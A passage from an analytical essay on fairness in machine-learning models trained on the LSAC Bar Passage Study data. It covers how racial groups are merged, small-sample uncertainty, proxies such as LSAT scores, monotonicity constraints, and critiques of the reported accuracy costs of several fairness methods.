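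The non-white pass rate also combines groups that took bar exams of different difficulty, because Asian American and Mexican American candidates were especially likely to take the exam in the Far West.

Merging the groups can also hide a gap that remains after a method has achieved parity. Suppose a perfect predictor of first-time results is adjusted until it predicts a pass for the same share of white and non-white students. If the share for white students stays at 91.9 percent, the adjusted model must predict a pass for 762 of the 1,069 non-white students who failed.

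Nothing in the definition of demographic parity determines which 762. The model could choose all 541 who are not Black and only 221 of the 528 who are:

| Group | Actual first-time pass rate | Share predicted to pass after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| All non-white groups | 71.9% | 91.9% |
| Black | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Non-white, not Black | 77.8% | 100% |

The parity difference between white and non-white students is now zero, but Black students are still 14 points behind white students. This example distributes the extra passes in the most extreme way. A real method would probably produce a milder version of this result if the Black students who failed tended to be further from the model's dividing line than the other non-white students. A researcher who reports only the merged result would not notice the remaining gap for Black students.

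Comparing Black students with everyone else, as Chhikara and colleagues do with their applicants, avoids this problem but groups Puerto Rican and American Indian students, whose pass rates are much closer to those of Black students, with white students. White students make up 89 percent of "everyone else" in the BPS, so the smaller groups' results barely affect the combined pass rate. Wightman found that race was still related to first-time results when Black candidates were excluded, so the differences are not only between Black students and others.

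The copy that fairml documents has separate categories for Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and "other" students, but not for Mexican American, Puerto Rican or American Indian students. If its Hispanic category combines the three Hispanic groups in Wightman's tables, their joint eventual pass rate is 87.7 percent. That is close to the rate for Mexican American students (88.4 percent) but well above the rate for Puerto Rican students (79.7 percent).

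Keeping all eight groups separate has a cost, because some are too small for reliable measurement. With only 107 American Indian exam takers, the margin of error on their eventual pass rate is about 7 points in either direction, compared with about 2 points for Black students. (These are approximate 95 percent margins, which treat the students as a random sample.)

Testing a model makes the problem worse, since researchers measure fairness only on the part of the data that they held back from training. Le Quy and colleagues hold back 30 percent, in a single random split. For Wightman's full data and the eventual result, that would leave roughly these numbers:

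| Group | Students in the test set | Students who never passed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5,786 | 192 |
| Black | 410 | 92 |
| Asian American | 288 | 23 |
| Puerto Rican | 38 | 8 |
| American Indian | 32 | 6 |

The false positive rates in equalized odds depend only on the students who failed. The test set has six such American Indian students, so changing one prediction moves their rate by 17 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for Black students. A large equalized odds gap for American Indian students could therefore be due to chance in which six ended up in the test set.

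Repeating the split many times shows how much the results vary but doesn't add people to the study. For the smallest groups, it makes sense to report counts and margins of error alongside the rates. The Black, Asian American and white groups are large enough to compare pass rates separately, so small numbers are not a good reason to merge Black and Asian American students into one category.

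## What do scores, grades, income and school tier predict, and what do they reveal about race?

Law school grades predict the bar result better than anything else in the BPS. Wightman calculated how strongly each feature correlates with passing at the first attempt (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Wightman then fitted a logistic regression with law school grades and LSAT scores, and added other features one at a time to see whether the predictions improved.

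| Feature | Correlation with first-time pass | Improvement over law school grades and LSAT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Law school GPA, adjusted | 0.41 | Already in the model |
| LSAT score | 0.30 | Already in the model |
| UGPA | 0.18 | Almost none |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.08 | Almost none |
| Socioeconomic index | 0.06 | None |
| School cluster | Not an ordered scale | Small |

In the version of the model that includes school cluster, each extra unit of law school grades multiplies the odds of passing by 4.87, and each extra LSAT point multiplies them by 1.08. These figures exaggerate the difference because one unit of grades is about a standard deviation, while a standard deviation of LSAT scores is 5.5 points. A rise of 5.5 points multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so grades are still a much stronger predictor. If the model predicts a 90 percent chance of passing for one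 student, it predicts 65 percent for an otherwise identical student whose law school grades are one standard deviation lower, and about 85 percent for one whose LSAT score is one standard deviation lower.

Differences in grades matter most among weaker students. Among white graduates of cluster 4 schools, 57 percent of those with adjusted grades near −2 passed the bar at the first attempt, compared with 82 percent of those near −1, 96 percent near 0 and almost 100 percent near 1.

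Wightman tested how well the 1998 model ranks people by pairing every examinee who passed with every examinee who failed. Using only law school grades and LSAT scores, the model assigned a higher chance of passing to the one who passed in 87 percent of pairs. This measure is nearly the same as what machine-learning researchers call the AUC. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.872 for logistic regression and 0.878 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The two studies cover slightly different students, but newer methods do not seem to predict much better than the 1998 model.

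UGPA adds so little because it overlaps with the other two measures, correlating 0.34 with law school grades and 0.25 with LSAT scores. Adding it left the share of correctly ranked pairs unchanged to four decimal places. UGPA could still be useful to an admissions office, which has no law school grades to use. Le Quy and colleagues find a direct link between UGPA and the bar result in their Bayesian network, but they divide each numerical feature into just "high" and "low". This discards much of the information in law school grades, so UGPA may add more in their network than it would alongside the full grades.

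Adding school cluster raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 87.0 to 87.2 percent. Its effect is concentrated among students with low grades and scores. Wightman's model gives such a student an 82 percent chance of passing from a cluster 3 school and a 67 percent chance from a cluster 6 school. For a student with high grades and scores, the chances are 99 and 98 percent.

The cluster column may be more useful in the released data than these figures suggest. The released grades, unlike those in Wightman's models, are not adjusted for differences between schools, so the cluster is the main clue to how strong a student's classmates were. Models should treat it as six categories rather than a scale, because cluster 3 graduates passed at a higher rate than cluster 2 graduates (91.1 against 89.7 percent).

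### Family income

Wightman's socioeconomic index did not improve the predictions. Wightman explains that selection before law school may already have removed most of the effect of class. By 1961, researchers had found that students from better-off families were more likely to choose law, and the same was true of the 1991 class. People whose background kept them out of college or law school never took the bar exam, so a comparison of examinees misses this effect. LSAT scores may also reflect some of the effect of class, as they have a correlation of 0.19 with the index.

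The overall result hides differences between groups. The table gives first-time pass rates by socioeconomic category.

| Group | Lower-middle | Middle | Upper-middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.0% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Black | 60.1% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.8% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 83.5% |
| Asian American | 73.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 83.7% |

The difference between the top and bottom categories is 17 points for Hispanic examinees and less than 2 for white ones. White examinees make up 84 percent of the total, so a single estimate for everyone mostly describes them. (These rates do not hold LSAT scores or grades equal, so class may matter here partly through both.)

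Wightman built this index from five questionnaire answers: each parent's education, each parent's occupation, and family income when the student was in high school. The "family income" column in the common copies is a different measure, probably the last of these answers. If so, it records family income during high school as the student remembered it, and is weak evidence of who could afford a bar preparation course or a second attempt. Wightman's result is only indirect evidence about the column, since the models used the whole index.

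### How strongly each feature is related to race

One way to measure a proxy feature is to see how the racial make-up of the students changes with its value. Black examinees are 5.9 percent of everyone whose race and bar result Wightman had. Wightman's counts give these shares for parts of the file:

| Examinees | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| LSAT at or above the class mean | 1.3% |
| LSAT below the class mean | 11.4% |
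| Cluster 1 | 6.3% |
| Cluster 2 | 5.5% |
| Cluster 3 | 6.3% |
| Cluster 4 | 3.8% |
| Cluster 5 | 3.4% |
| Cluster 6 | 39.5% |

The odds that an examinee is Black are about nine times as high below the mean LSAT score as above it. School cluster is a weak proxy for race except in cluster 6, which probably includes some of the historically Black law schools.

The strength of a proxy also depends on the groups compared. The next table shows how far each group's average is below the white average, in standard deviations of the white students' values. The table uses law school grades standardised within each school.

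| Group | LSAT | UGPA | Law school grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.66 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| Mexican American | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Asian American | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

LSAT scores are the strongest proxy for the difference between Black and white students. For Asian American students, law school grades are a stronger proxy than LSAT scores or undergraduate GPA. A researcher who drops the LSAT column to protect both groups would therefore leave most of the information about Asian American students in place.

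A feature can also be a good proxy for race but a poor predictor of passing. The socioeconomic index does not improve predictions of passing, yet about 49 percent of Black examinees are in its lowest category, compared with 21 percent of white examinees. Black examinees are also slightly over-represented in the highest category (28 against 25 percent), so a simple correlation would understate how much the index reveals about race.

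Two proxies for gender can cancel out when a model uses both. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, show that women in the data tend to have higher UGPAs than men but lower LSAT scores. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, trained a logistic regression on both features to predict whether a student's first-year law grades would be above the median. The model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.004 with gender.

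Both features are related to race in the same direction. The predictions of Coston's model correlate 0.39 with whether a student is white, but only 0.29 with passing the bar, the outcome the model was trained on. They correlate 0.27 with final grades and 0.22 with first-year grades. The correlation with race is more striking because only 7 percent of the students in Coston's file are non-white, and such an imbalance tends to lower a correlation.

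Coston also proposes a formal test. A model passes if it predicts legitimate outcomes, such as grades, better than it predicts race. The logistic regression passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats the failure on race as inconclusive rather than as proof of a fault.

The racial imbalance weakens this second piece of evidence. If a model ignored every feature and gave each student a 93 percent chance of being white, its average log loss (a standard measure of error that Coston suggests) would be about 0.25. If it gave each student a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, its log loss would be 0.69. Race would therefore look easier to predict than grades even if LSAT scores and UGPA had no relation to race. Coston recalibrates the predictions for each outcome to make the errors comparable, but that would not remove this difference because both sets of predictions are already calibrated.

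### Why a strong proxy rarely identifies anyone

About 88 percent of Black examinees scored below the mean on the LSAT, but 89 percent of the examinees who scored below the mean are not Black. Both statements are true because Black examinees are a small part of the file. The calculation starts from the odds before anything is known about the student:

odds after seeing a feature = odds before × (share of Black examinees with that feature ÷ share of other examinees with it)

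With no other information, the odds that an examinee is Black are about 1 to 16. Knowing that the examinee scored below the mean raises the odds to about 1 to 8, because 88 percent of Black examinees did so, compared with 43 percent of others. Attendance at a cluster 6 school alone raises them from 1 to 16 to about 1 to 1.5, because 18 percent of Black examinees attended one, compared with 1.7 percent of others. Even at those schools, a guess that a particular student was Black would be wrong more often than right. The other 82 percent of Black examinees attended schools in the remaining clusters, where knowing the cluster reveals little about a student's race.

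Race is easier to infer from high credentials than from low ones. Rothstein and Yoon combined LSAT scores and UGPA into a single index and found limited overlap between the groups. The 95th percentile of Black students is at the 54th percentile of white students, and the 5th percentile of white students is at the 61st percentile of Black students. A student well above the white median is therefore very unlikely to be Black. Three quarters of the Black students are in the bottom fifth of the index, but they make up only about a quarter of that fifth because there are so few Black students in the data.

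A model can treat groups differently without identifying individuals. A rule that selected every examinee at or above the mean LSAT score would select 59 percent of white examinees and 12 percent of Black examinees without using race. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* reports that the share of Black students moves mostly in one direction as the predicted chance of passing rises, so the prediction is also a proxy for race.

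### What happens when race is removed from the inputs

Narla happened to analyse the same 18,692 rows twice, once with race among the model's inputs and once without it. These were the demographic parity differences:

| Model | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.342 |

Removing race made almost no difference. The two runs also differed in other data preparation steps, as Narla points out, so even the small change for gradient boosting may have another cause. If Narla held back a fifth of the rows for testing, as in some of the study's other datasets, and the file has the make-up described next, about 240 of the test students were Black, and a change of 0.009 would be about two predictions.

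These gaps are much larger than the 20-point gap between white and non-white first-time pass rates, probably because the file contains only white and Black students. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023), which uses a file with the same number of rows, reports 16,856 first-time passes. Le Quy and colleagues' larger copy has about 17,500 white students, of whom 92.1 percent passed. If the smaller file includes all of these white students, its roughly 1,200 other students passed at a rate of a little over 60 percent. That matches the Black first-time rate of 61.4 percent and is well below the 71.9 percent for all non-white students.

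Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions widens the gap further. Narla's figures for gradient boosting with race as an input imply that the model predicted a pass for about 98 percent of white students and 63 percent of Black students. A model that predicts "pass" whenever the probability is above 50 percent predicts it for almost all white students, because nearly all of them, including most of those who will fail, have a better than even chance of passing.

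If a model trained without race still gives racial groups different average predictions, that gap is not, by itself, evidence that the model uses the other features as a substitute for race. A simpler explanation is that the groups differ in grades and LSAT scores, which predict the bar result even among white students alone. A model trained only on white students would still use them, and would still give lower average predictions to a group with lower grades and scores. Wightman found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how strongly law school grades and LSAT scores relate to passing. Adding ethnicity to a model that already included both made little difference to how well it ranked examinees.

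### When a model without race is too optimistic

Leaving race out can cause the opposite problem. Among examinees at or above the mean LSAT score, 95 percent of white and 88 percent of Black examinees passed on the first attempt. White examinees below the mean passed at nearly the same rate as Black examinees above it. A model that uses only LSAT scores gives the same prediction to everyone with the same score. Since most examinees are white, that prediction will be close to the white pass rate.

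The simplest such model has two predictions, one for each side of the mean. Wightman's counts show how it would do:

| | Model's prediction for everyone | White examinees who passed | Black examinees who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT at or above the mean | 94.9% | 95.4% | 88.2% |
| LSAT below the mean | 81.2% | 87.0% | 57.6% |
| Average over both rows | | 91.9% | 61.4% |

On average, this model predicts an 83 percent chance of passing for Black examinees, which is 21 points too high, and 89 percent for white examinees, which is about 3 points too low. These errors shrink the gap between the two averages to about 6 points, so the model looks much fairer by a parity measure than an accurate model would.

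Some of that error comes from the broad categories. Below the mean, white examinees averaged 32.9, compared with 29.3 to 31 in the other groups, so a model that used exact scores would correct part of the error. Above the mean, the averages were close (40.8 for white examinees, 39.6 to 41 for the others), which makes the 7-point difference there better evidence of overprediction.

Law school grades remove most of the rest. Wightman compared examinees with the same LSAT score and adjusted law school grades:

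| Group | Odds of passing relative to white examinees | Chance of passing when a comparable white examinee has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican American | 0.88 (not statistically significant) | 89% |
| Black | 0.76 | 87% |
| Asian American | 0.67 | 86% |
| Hispanic | 0.65 | 85% |

For Black examinees, the remaining difference is about 3 points at this level. It is larger for Asian American and Hispanic examinees, whose overall pass rates are much higher, so a group's total gap does not reliably indicate how much a model without race will overpredict its pass rate. Differences in where the groups took the exam may explain part of these remaining differences. Adding ethnicity improved the fit less when the model already included region, but the improvement was still statistically significant.

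Overprediction for one group is a failure of calibration. Writing X for the features a model uses, a model without race can at best estimate

P(pass | X) = the average of P(pass | X, group), weighted by each group's share of the people with those features

If groups with the same X pass at different rates, this average cannot be right for all of them. Adding race to the inputs can fix this, and so can adding a feature that explains the difference, such as law school grades. Part of the difference may also come from measurement error. If the LSAT measures preparation imperfectly, two people with the same score may differ in preparation, and a group's average then contains some information that the individual score does not.

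Overprediction would benefit Black applicants if a school used the predictions to award places. If the school instead offered extra teaching to students with low predicted chances, it would overlook some Black students who needed the help.

### Keep, drop or constrain the features?

The strongest case for keeping race among the inputs is that it can help a school find students at risk of failing the bar. The school needs accurate probabilities, and a model without race can be too optimistic about some students. But including race gives two students with otherwise identical records different predictions, which many people would regard as unfair in itself. This objection is stronger for predictions made late in the degree than for predictions from LSAT scores alone, because race adds little accuracy once the model includes law school grades.

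Whether to drop a proxy depends on the feature. The socioeconomic index is related to race and adds nothing to the predictions, so a model loses little without it, though the Hispanic and Asian American pass rates above are a reason to check those groups separately. The decision is much harder for the LSAT because it is both the strongest proxy for the difference between Black and white students and the best predictor available at admission.

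Coston's experiment shows that information about race is closely connected to information that predicts bar passage. Coston used adversarial training rather than deleting a feature. In this method, a second model is trained to predict race from the first model's internal summary of each student, and the first is penalised when the second is correct. The correlation between the first model's predictions and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, but their correlation with passing the bar also fell, from 0.29 to 0.14. When a model fails the validity test even with ample data, Coston recommends reconsidering what it is supposed to predict before trying to repair it with fairness methods.

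A third approach keeps the features but restricts how a model can use them. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained a neural network to predict bar passage from LSAT score and UGPA. For students with an LSAT score of 15, the network rated a UGPA of 2.7 above one of 3.5. For students with a UGPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Gradient boosting made similar mistakes.

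The network had 19,064 training examples, but very few students have scores that low (15 is about four standard deviations below the mean). In such sparse regions, a flexible model can fit the accidents of a few cases. Wang and Gupta's remedy is a monotonicity constraint, which requires that

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0

where z is the feature in question, such as the LSAT score, and x is everything else about the student. In other words, a higher score must never lower a prediction if nothing else changes. Wang and Gupta call this a deontological rule because it governs how the model treats each person, whereas parity and equalized odds concern the results for whole groups.

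The constraints did not reduce accuracy. Wang and Gupta's constrained model was right 94.97 percent of the time on the test data, compared with 94.89 percent for the same kind of model without constraints. This is weaker evidence for the constraints than it seems, because the outcome is probably the eventual pass, and always predicting a pass would also be right about 95 percent of the time. The better argument for the rule is that, with no visible loss of accuracy, it prevents a kind of mistake that a school could not defend to the student concerned.

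The monotonicity rule is harder to justify when features overlap. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* applies it to every grade in the file and also requires recent grades to count more than older ones. It argues that an unconstrained model was unfair to students who did well in their first year and could discourage first-year students from working hard. But if two students finish with the same overall average, the one with the better first year must have done worse later, and that decline may be a real warning sign. If so, the constraint removes useful information to avoid penalising good work.

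Monotonicity does not close the racial gap either. If predictions can only rise with LSAT scores, a group with lower scores will generally receive lower predictions. Wang and Gupta also consider applying the rule to a feature such as income, so that a poorer student never receives a lower prediction than a richer one with the same record. They prove that this limits the gap between the groups' average predictions:

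average for richer students ≤ C × average for poorer students

Here C is the largest ratio, across all records, of a record's frequency among richer students to its frequency among poorer students. On the bar data, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. If poorer students have an average predicted chance of passing of 90 percent, any C above 1.11 allows richer students an average of 100 percent.

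Wang and Gupta show that a model can satisfy parity between groups while violating monotonicity by any amount, which means it can still penalise individuals for better scores. A school that cares about both properties therefore has to check for each.

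## How much accuracy does fairness cost on this data?

Making a model fairer seems to reduce its accuracy very little on the bar data. Accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point in the best-known early experiment, though a 2026 study reports a loss of nearly 16 points on similar records. The results differ so much mainly because almost everyone in the file passes, which makes accuracy a poor measure of whether a model can tell who will fail.

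### An early result: a tenth of a point

The penalty that Bechavod and Ligett add to logistic regression uses each student's score, θᵀx, which is a sum of the student's features x weighted by θ. The model predicts a pass when the score is above zero. The false positive penalty compares the average scores of the students who failed in each group:

R_FP = | θᵀ(x̄_A − x̄_B) |

Here x̄_A holds the average features of the students in group A who failed, and x̄_B does the same for group B. The false negative penalty, R_FN, makes the same comparison among students who passed. A second version of each penalty squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

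−log-likelihood + c × R_FP + c × R_FN + q‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the model fits the data well. The last term discourages large weights, a standard way to limit overfitting, and c sets the strength of the penalty for unfairness.

From the models trained at different values of c, Bechavod and Ligett chose the one with the lowest sum of error rate, false positive gap and false negative gap on the training data. They used 20,839 records with 17 features, trained on 30 percent of them and tested on the other 70 percent, because their software was unstable on large training sets. These are the averages of five random splits:

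| Model | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.951 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| With absolute-value penalty | 0.950 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| With squared penalty | 0.950 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty removed nearly all of a 16-point gap and added about 15 mistakes among some 14,600 test students. Bechavod and Ligett conclude from this and three other datasets that fairness often requires almost no loss of accuracy.

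### The constant classifier does nearly as well

Predicting that everyone passes is 94.8 percent accurate on Wightman's eventual results and leaves no gap on either fairness measure. Bechavod and Ligett's models almost certainly predict eventual passing too, since ordinary logistic regression is only about 91 percent accurate on first-time results. If so, their fair models are about 0.2 points more accurate than predicting that everyone passes.

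The constant classifier also puts a ceiling on what fairness can cost. Nobody needs to pay more accuracy for parity or equalized odds than the distance between the best ordinary model and this rule:

| Study and outcome | Constant classifier | Ordinary logistic regression | Most that fairness need cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod and Ligett, eventual pass | 94.8% | 95.1% | 0.3 points |
| Le Quy and colleagues, first-time pass | 89.0% | 90.7% | 1.7 points |
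| Narla, first-time pass | 90.2% | 91.3% | 1.1 points |

(The first constant figure is Wightman's rate for all exam takers, because Bechavod and Ligett do not state the pass rate in their copy. The third comes from another study's count of passes in a file with the same number of rows as Narla's.)

Any sensible fairness method was therefore bound to lose little accuracy, so a small loss cannot show whether the fair model is still useful.

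Bechavod and Ligett's tables don't show whether their models turned into the constant classifier, because the tables give only the gaps in error rates between groups, not the rates themselves. A gap of zero could mean that a model correctly predicts half the failures in each group or none of them.

The second possibility is plausible because they chose the final model by minimising a sum of errors and gaps. On the test figures, this sum would be 0.049 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.229 for ordinary logistic regression and about 0.052 for the constant classifier, so minimising it would strongly favour a constant rule over the ordinary model. The paper also cites a result that, for many datasets and types of model, the only perfectly fair predictor without randomness may be a constant one.

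But the penalty doesn't force a model to be constant. It requires the groups' average scores to match, and since race is one of the features, the model could match them by adding a fixed amount to one group's scores while still ranking the students within each group. It is therefore an inference that the models came close to the constant rule. Bechavod and Ligett plotted the full curve and published their code, so anyone with the data can check this by rerunning the code and counting how many students each model predicts will fail.

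### What a perfect predictor would have to give up

A different calculation uses only each group's pass rate and size to find the smallest loss of accuracy that demographic parity could impose on a perfect model.

Let w be the white share of examinees and n the non-white share, with pass rates p_w and p_n. Suppose a model knows every result in advance but has to predict a pass for the same share, q, of both groups. In each group it must make at least enough mistakes to move from the true pass rate to q, so that

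lowest possible error rate = w × |p_w − q| + n × |q − p_n|

Any sensible q lies between the two pass rates. Raising q by one point within that range saves w points of error among white examinees and adds n points among non-white ones. White examinees are the larger group, so the model should raise q all the way to the white pass rate. The first term then disappears, which leaves

minimum loss = n × (p_w − p_n)

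For the eventual result, this is 0.165 × 11.4 = 1.9 points, or about 433 people. For the first-time result, it is 0.165 × 20.1 = 3.3 points, or 762 people. The next table adds the same calculation for a file with only white and Black examinees.

| Groups and outcome | Gap in pass rates | Smaller group's share | Minimum loss | Highest accuracy at exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-white, eventual | 11.4 points | 16.5% | 1.9 points | 98.1% |
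| White and non-white, first-time | 20.1 points | 16.5% | 3.3 points | 96.7% |
| White and Black, eventual | 19.0 points | 6.6% | 1.3 points | 98.7% |
| White and Black, first-time | 30.5 points | 6.6% | 2.0 points | 98.0% |

Parity requires only a small loss of accuracy here because the smaller group is small. If the white and non-white groups were the same size, the minimum loss would be half the gap in pass rates, or 5.7 points for the eventual result and 10 for the first-time result. The comparison between white and Black examinees has the largest gaps in pass rates but the smallest losses, because there are so few Black examinees. A small loss therefore does not mean that the groups' results are similar.

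The average also doesn't show which group the mistakes affect. In the white and non-white comparison for the eventual result, all 433 mistakes are non-white examinees whom the model predicted would pass but who never did. They make up 77 percent of the 559 non-white examinees who never passed, while the model still identifies every white examinee who never passed. The model began with no equalized odds gap and now has a 77-point gap among examinees who never passed. If a school used it to decide whom to tutor, most of the non-white students who needed help would not get any.

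The minimum loss of 1.9 points is compatible with the ceiling of 0.3 points for Bechavod and Ligett's data because the first figure starts from a perfect predictor and the second from an ordinary model. The ordinary model can lose less accuracy because it is barely more accurate than the constant classifier.

### A reported cost of 15 points

Narla tested a method that leaves the trained model alone and changes how its probabilities become predictions. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes a tool called ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses a separate cut-off for each racial group and, where necessary, picks at random between two cut-offs. With race removed from the model's own inputs, demographic parity came out as follows:

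| Model | Parity difference before | Parity difference after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 14.8 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 15.9 points |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 1.0 point |

(A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees.)

After adjustment, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 76.5 percent for logistic regression and from 91.0 to 75.1 percent for gradient boosting. The constant classifier is right about 90.2 percent of the time on this file and has a parity difference of zero. It beats both adjusted models on both measures, so demographic parity cannot explain why they lost so much accuracy.

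The likelier reason is that the method changed its goal. The original models used the standard cut-off of 50 percent, which makes accuracy as high as the probabilities allow. Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy instead:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of passers predicted to pass + share of failers predicted to fail)

The file has about nine passes for every failure. Balanced accuracy gives the two outcomes equal weight overall, so catching one failure counts as much as getting nine passes right. Without any fairness constraint, the best rule would be to predict a pass only when

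P(pass | features) > share of all students who pass ≈ 0.90

For a student with an 80 percent chance of passing, the ordinary model predicts a pass, while the new rule predicts failure and is wrong for four out of five such students. Across thousands of students, these errors lower accuracy a great deal, regardless of race.

Narla's other run on the same rows, which kept race among the inputs, shows the effect. For that run, Narla reported both the ratio and the difference between the groups' predicted pass rates. If both figures describe the model constrained for parity, gradient boosting predicted a pass for about 98 percent of white students before the constraint and 70 percent after it. For Black students, the share rose only from 63 to 67 percent. The gap narrowed mostly because the model predicted failure for many more white students, nearly all of whom passed.

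Narla acknowledges that the losses in accuracy come partly from the switch to maximising balanced accuracy. The study did not also maximise balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, so the 14.8-point loss cannot be used as an estimate of the constraint's own effect.

Nor is the adjusted model necessarily worse for every purpose. Its mistakes are the predicted failures who pass plus the actual failures it misses, so

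mistakes = predicted failures + actual failures − 2 × failures caught

If the two runs predicted failure for similar shares of students, gradient boosting correctly predicted roughly a quarter of the failures before the adjustment and three quarters after it. A school with plenty of tutors might well prefer the adjusted model even though it is less accurate. The constant classifier would not help the school choose whom to tutor, because it makes the same prediction for every student.

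Overfitting may explain why the random forest appears to reach parity while losing only one point of accuracy. Narla presents this result as a counterexample to the idea that large gains in fairness require large losses in accuracy. Random forests can fit their training data almost perfectly. In two of Narla's other datasets, the forest was right about at least 99.6 percent of its training records, and cut-offs chosen on those records worked poorly on new ones. If the same happened here, the method would have done little to make the forest predict more failures, and the forest would have kept predicting a pass for most people. The forest started below logistic regression, so its final accuracy was at most about 90.3 percent, no better than the constant classifier's. The equalized odds results also fit this explanation, since that constraint cut the gap from 0.518 to 0.016 for gradient boosting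 but only from 0.524 to 0.472 for the forest.

### How much of a gap is chance?

Differences of one or two points between methods are common in these tables, and many are too small to mean anything. A test set with 30 percent of Wightman's records contains only about 92 Black examinees who never passed, and the false positive rate for Black examinees depends on them alone. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a rate is

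standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With an error rate p near one half and n = 92, the standard error is about 5 points, and the 95 percent margin is about 10 points in either direction. The test set would also hold about 192 white examinees who never passed, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The uncertainty of the gap combines the two:

standard error of the gap = √(5.2² + 3.6²) ≈ 6.3 points

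A measured gap of 10 points could therefore come from a model that treats the two groups identically. The gap can be measured somewhat more precisely for first-time results, because more people fail. The same split contains about 158 Black and 467 white examinees who failed their first exam, which reduces the standard error of the gap to about 4.6 points.

Some of the differences in Narla's results are within this range. After the equalized odds constraint was applied, the gap was 0.061 for logistic regression and 0.016 for gradient boosting. If the test set held a fifth of the rows, it contained roughly 92 Black and 275 white students who failed, which gives each gap a standard error of 0.06. These figures therefore aren't evidence that the constraint works better with gradient boosting.

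Whether Bechavod and Ligett's models were close to the constant rule remains open, but chance variation gives indirect evidence that they were. If their penalised model had caught half the failures in each group, then even if it were perfectly fair, luck would typically leave a gap of about 3 points between the groups' rates in test sets of their size, assuming a white and non-white comparison and Wightman's pass rates. They report gaps of 1 point and of less than half a point. Gaps that small are much easier to explain if the models predicted a pass for nearly everyone who failed, because a rate close to 100 percent hardly varies from one test set to another.

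Bechavod and Ligett averaged over five random splits, but this removes only part of the uncertainty, because all five draw on the same thousand or so people who failed the bar.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, recommend a more thorough procedure, the nested bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then splits this sample into a training part and a validation part, resamples the training part many times, fits a fair model to each resample, and measures its accuracy and fairness on the validation part. Repeating the whole process gives many pairs of accuracy and fairness measurements instead of one. The share of these pairs that exceed an acceptable level of unfairness estimates the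 risk of deploying an unfair model.

Panero and colleagues add that the penalty should be larger for falling short of a fairness target than for exceeding it, since a model that is fairer than required is usable and one that is less fair may be illegal. They also argue that adjusting predictions after training, as Narla does, makes the risk harder to estimate. Such a method treats the trained model as a black box and so ignores the uncertainty in how it was fitted.

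Bechavod and Ligett mention another source of false precision, which is choosing a method's settings after looking at the test results. They chose their own model using only the training data, but for three rival methods, tested on records of criminal defendants, they had to rely on published results whose settings had been chosen this way. This favours settings that did well on the test set by chance. The bar data has so few failures in the smaller groups that chance can easily improve the measured fairness by several points.

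### Other results from 2025 and 2026

In *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model prepares the data and chooses the settings for a fair classifier. Dai and colleagues asked for a gap of about 5 points in either demographic parity or equalized odds, and tried five language models with two training methods. On the bar data, 19 of the 20 runs had an accuracy between 89.5 and 90.7 percent. The other run had almost exactly the requested gap, but its accuracy was only 72.5 percent.

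The accuracies are less impressive when compared with a constant classifier that predicts every student will pass, which is right between 88.6 and 90.2 percent of the time on first-time results, depending on the copy of the data. The paper reports neither that baseline nor the accuracy of an unconstrained model on the bar data, so its results cannot show how much accuracy was lost by imposing fairness. The run at 72.5 percent is still a useful warning, because it met the fairness target while making perhaps 17 more mistakes per 100 students than the constant classifier.

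*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the measure of performance. A tabular foundation model learns from many artificial tables, then uses labelled examples from a new table to make predictions on it without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained theirs, FairTFM, to hide information about the protected attribute. They compared it with XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, used alone and with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. The averages below cover 12 tasks, two of which use the bar data, one with race as the protected attribute and one with gender.

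| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost with a parity constraint | 0.777 | 0.695 | 0.062 |
| FairTFM, mild fairness setting | 0.752 | 0.803 | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, strong fairness setting | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.011 |

The constraint on XGBoost barely lowers accuracy, while the mild version of FairTFM lowers it by almost 3 points. The constraint lowers AUC, the share of passer-failer pairs that a model ranks correctly, by 11 points, while FairTFM does not lower it. The reductions method produces a random mixture of yes-or-no classifiers, which keeps most decisions right but discards much of the detail in the original probabilities. This matters little to a school that only needs a yes or no, but a lot to one that wants to rank students by their need for help. We cannot tell from these averages how large either effect is on the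 bar data alone.

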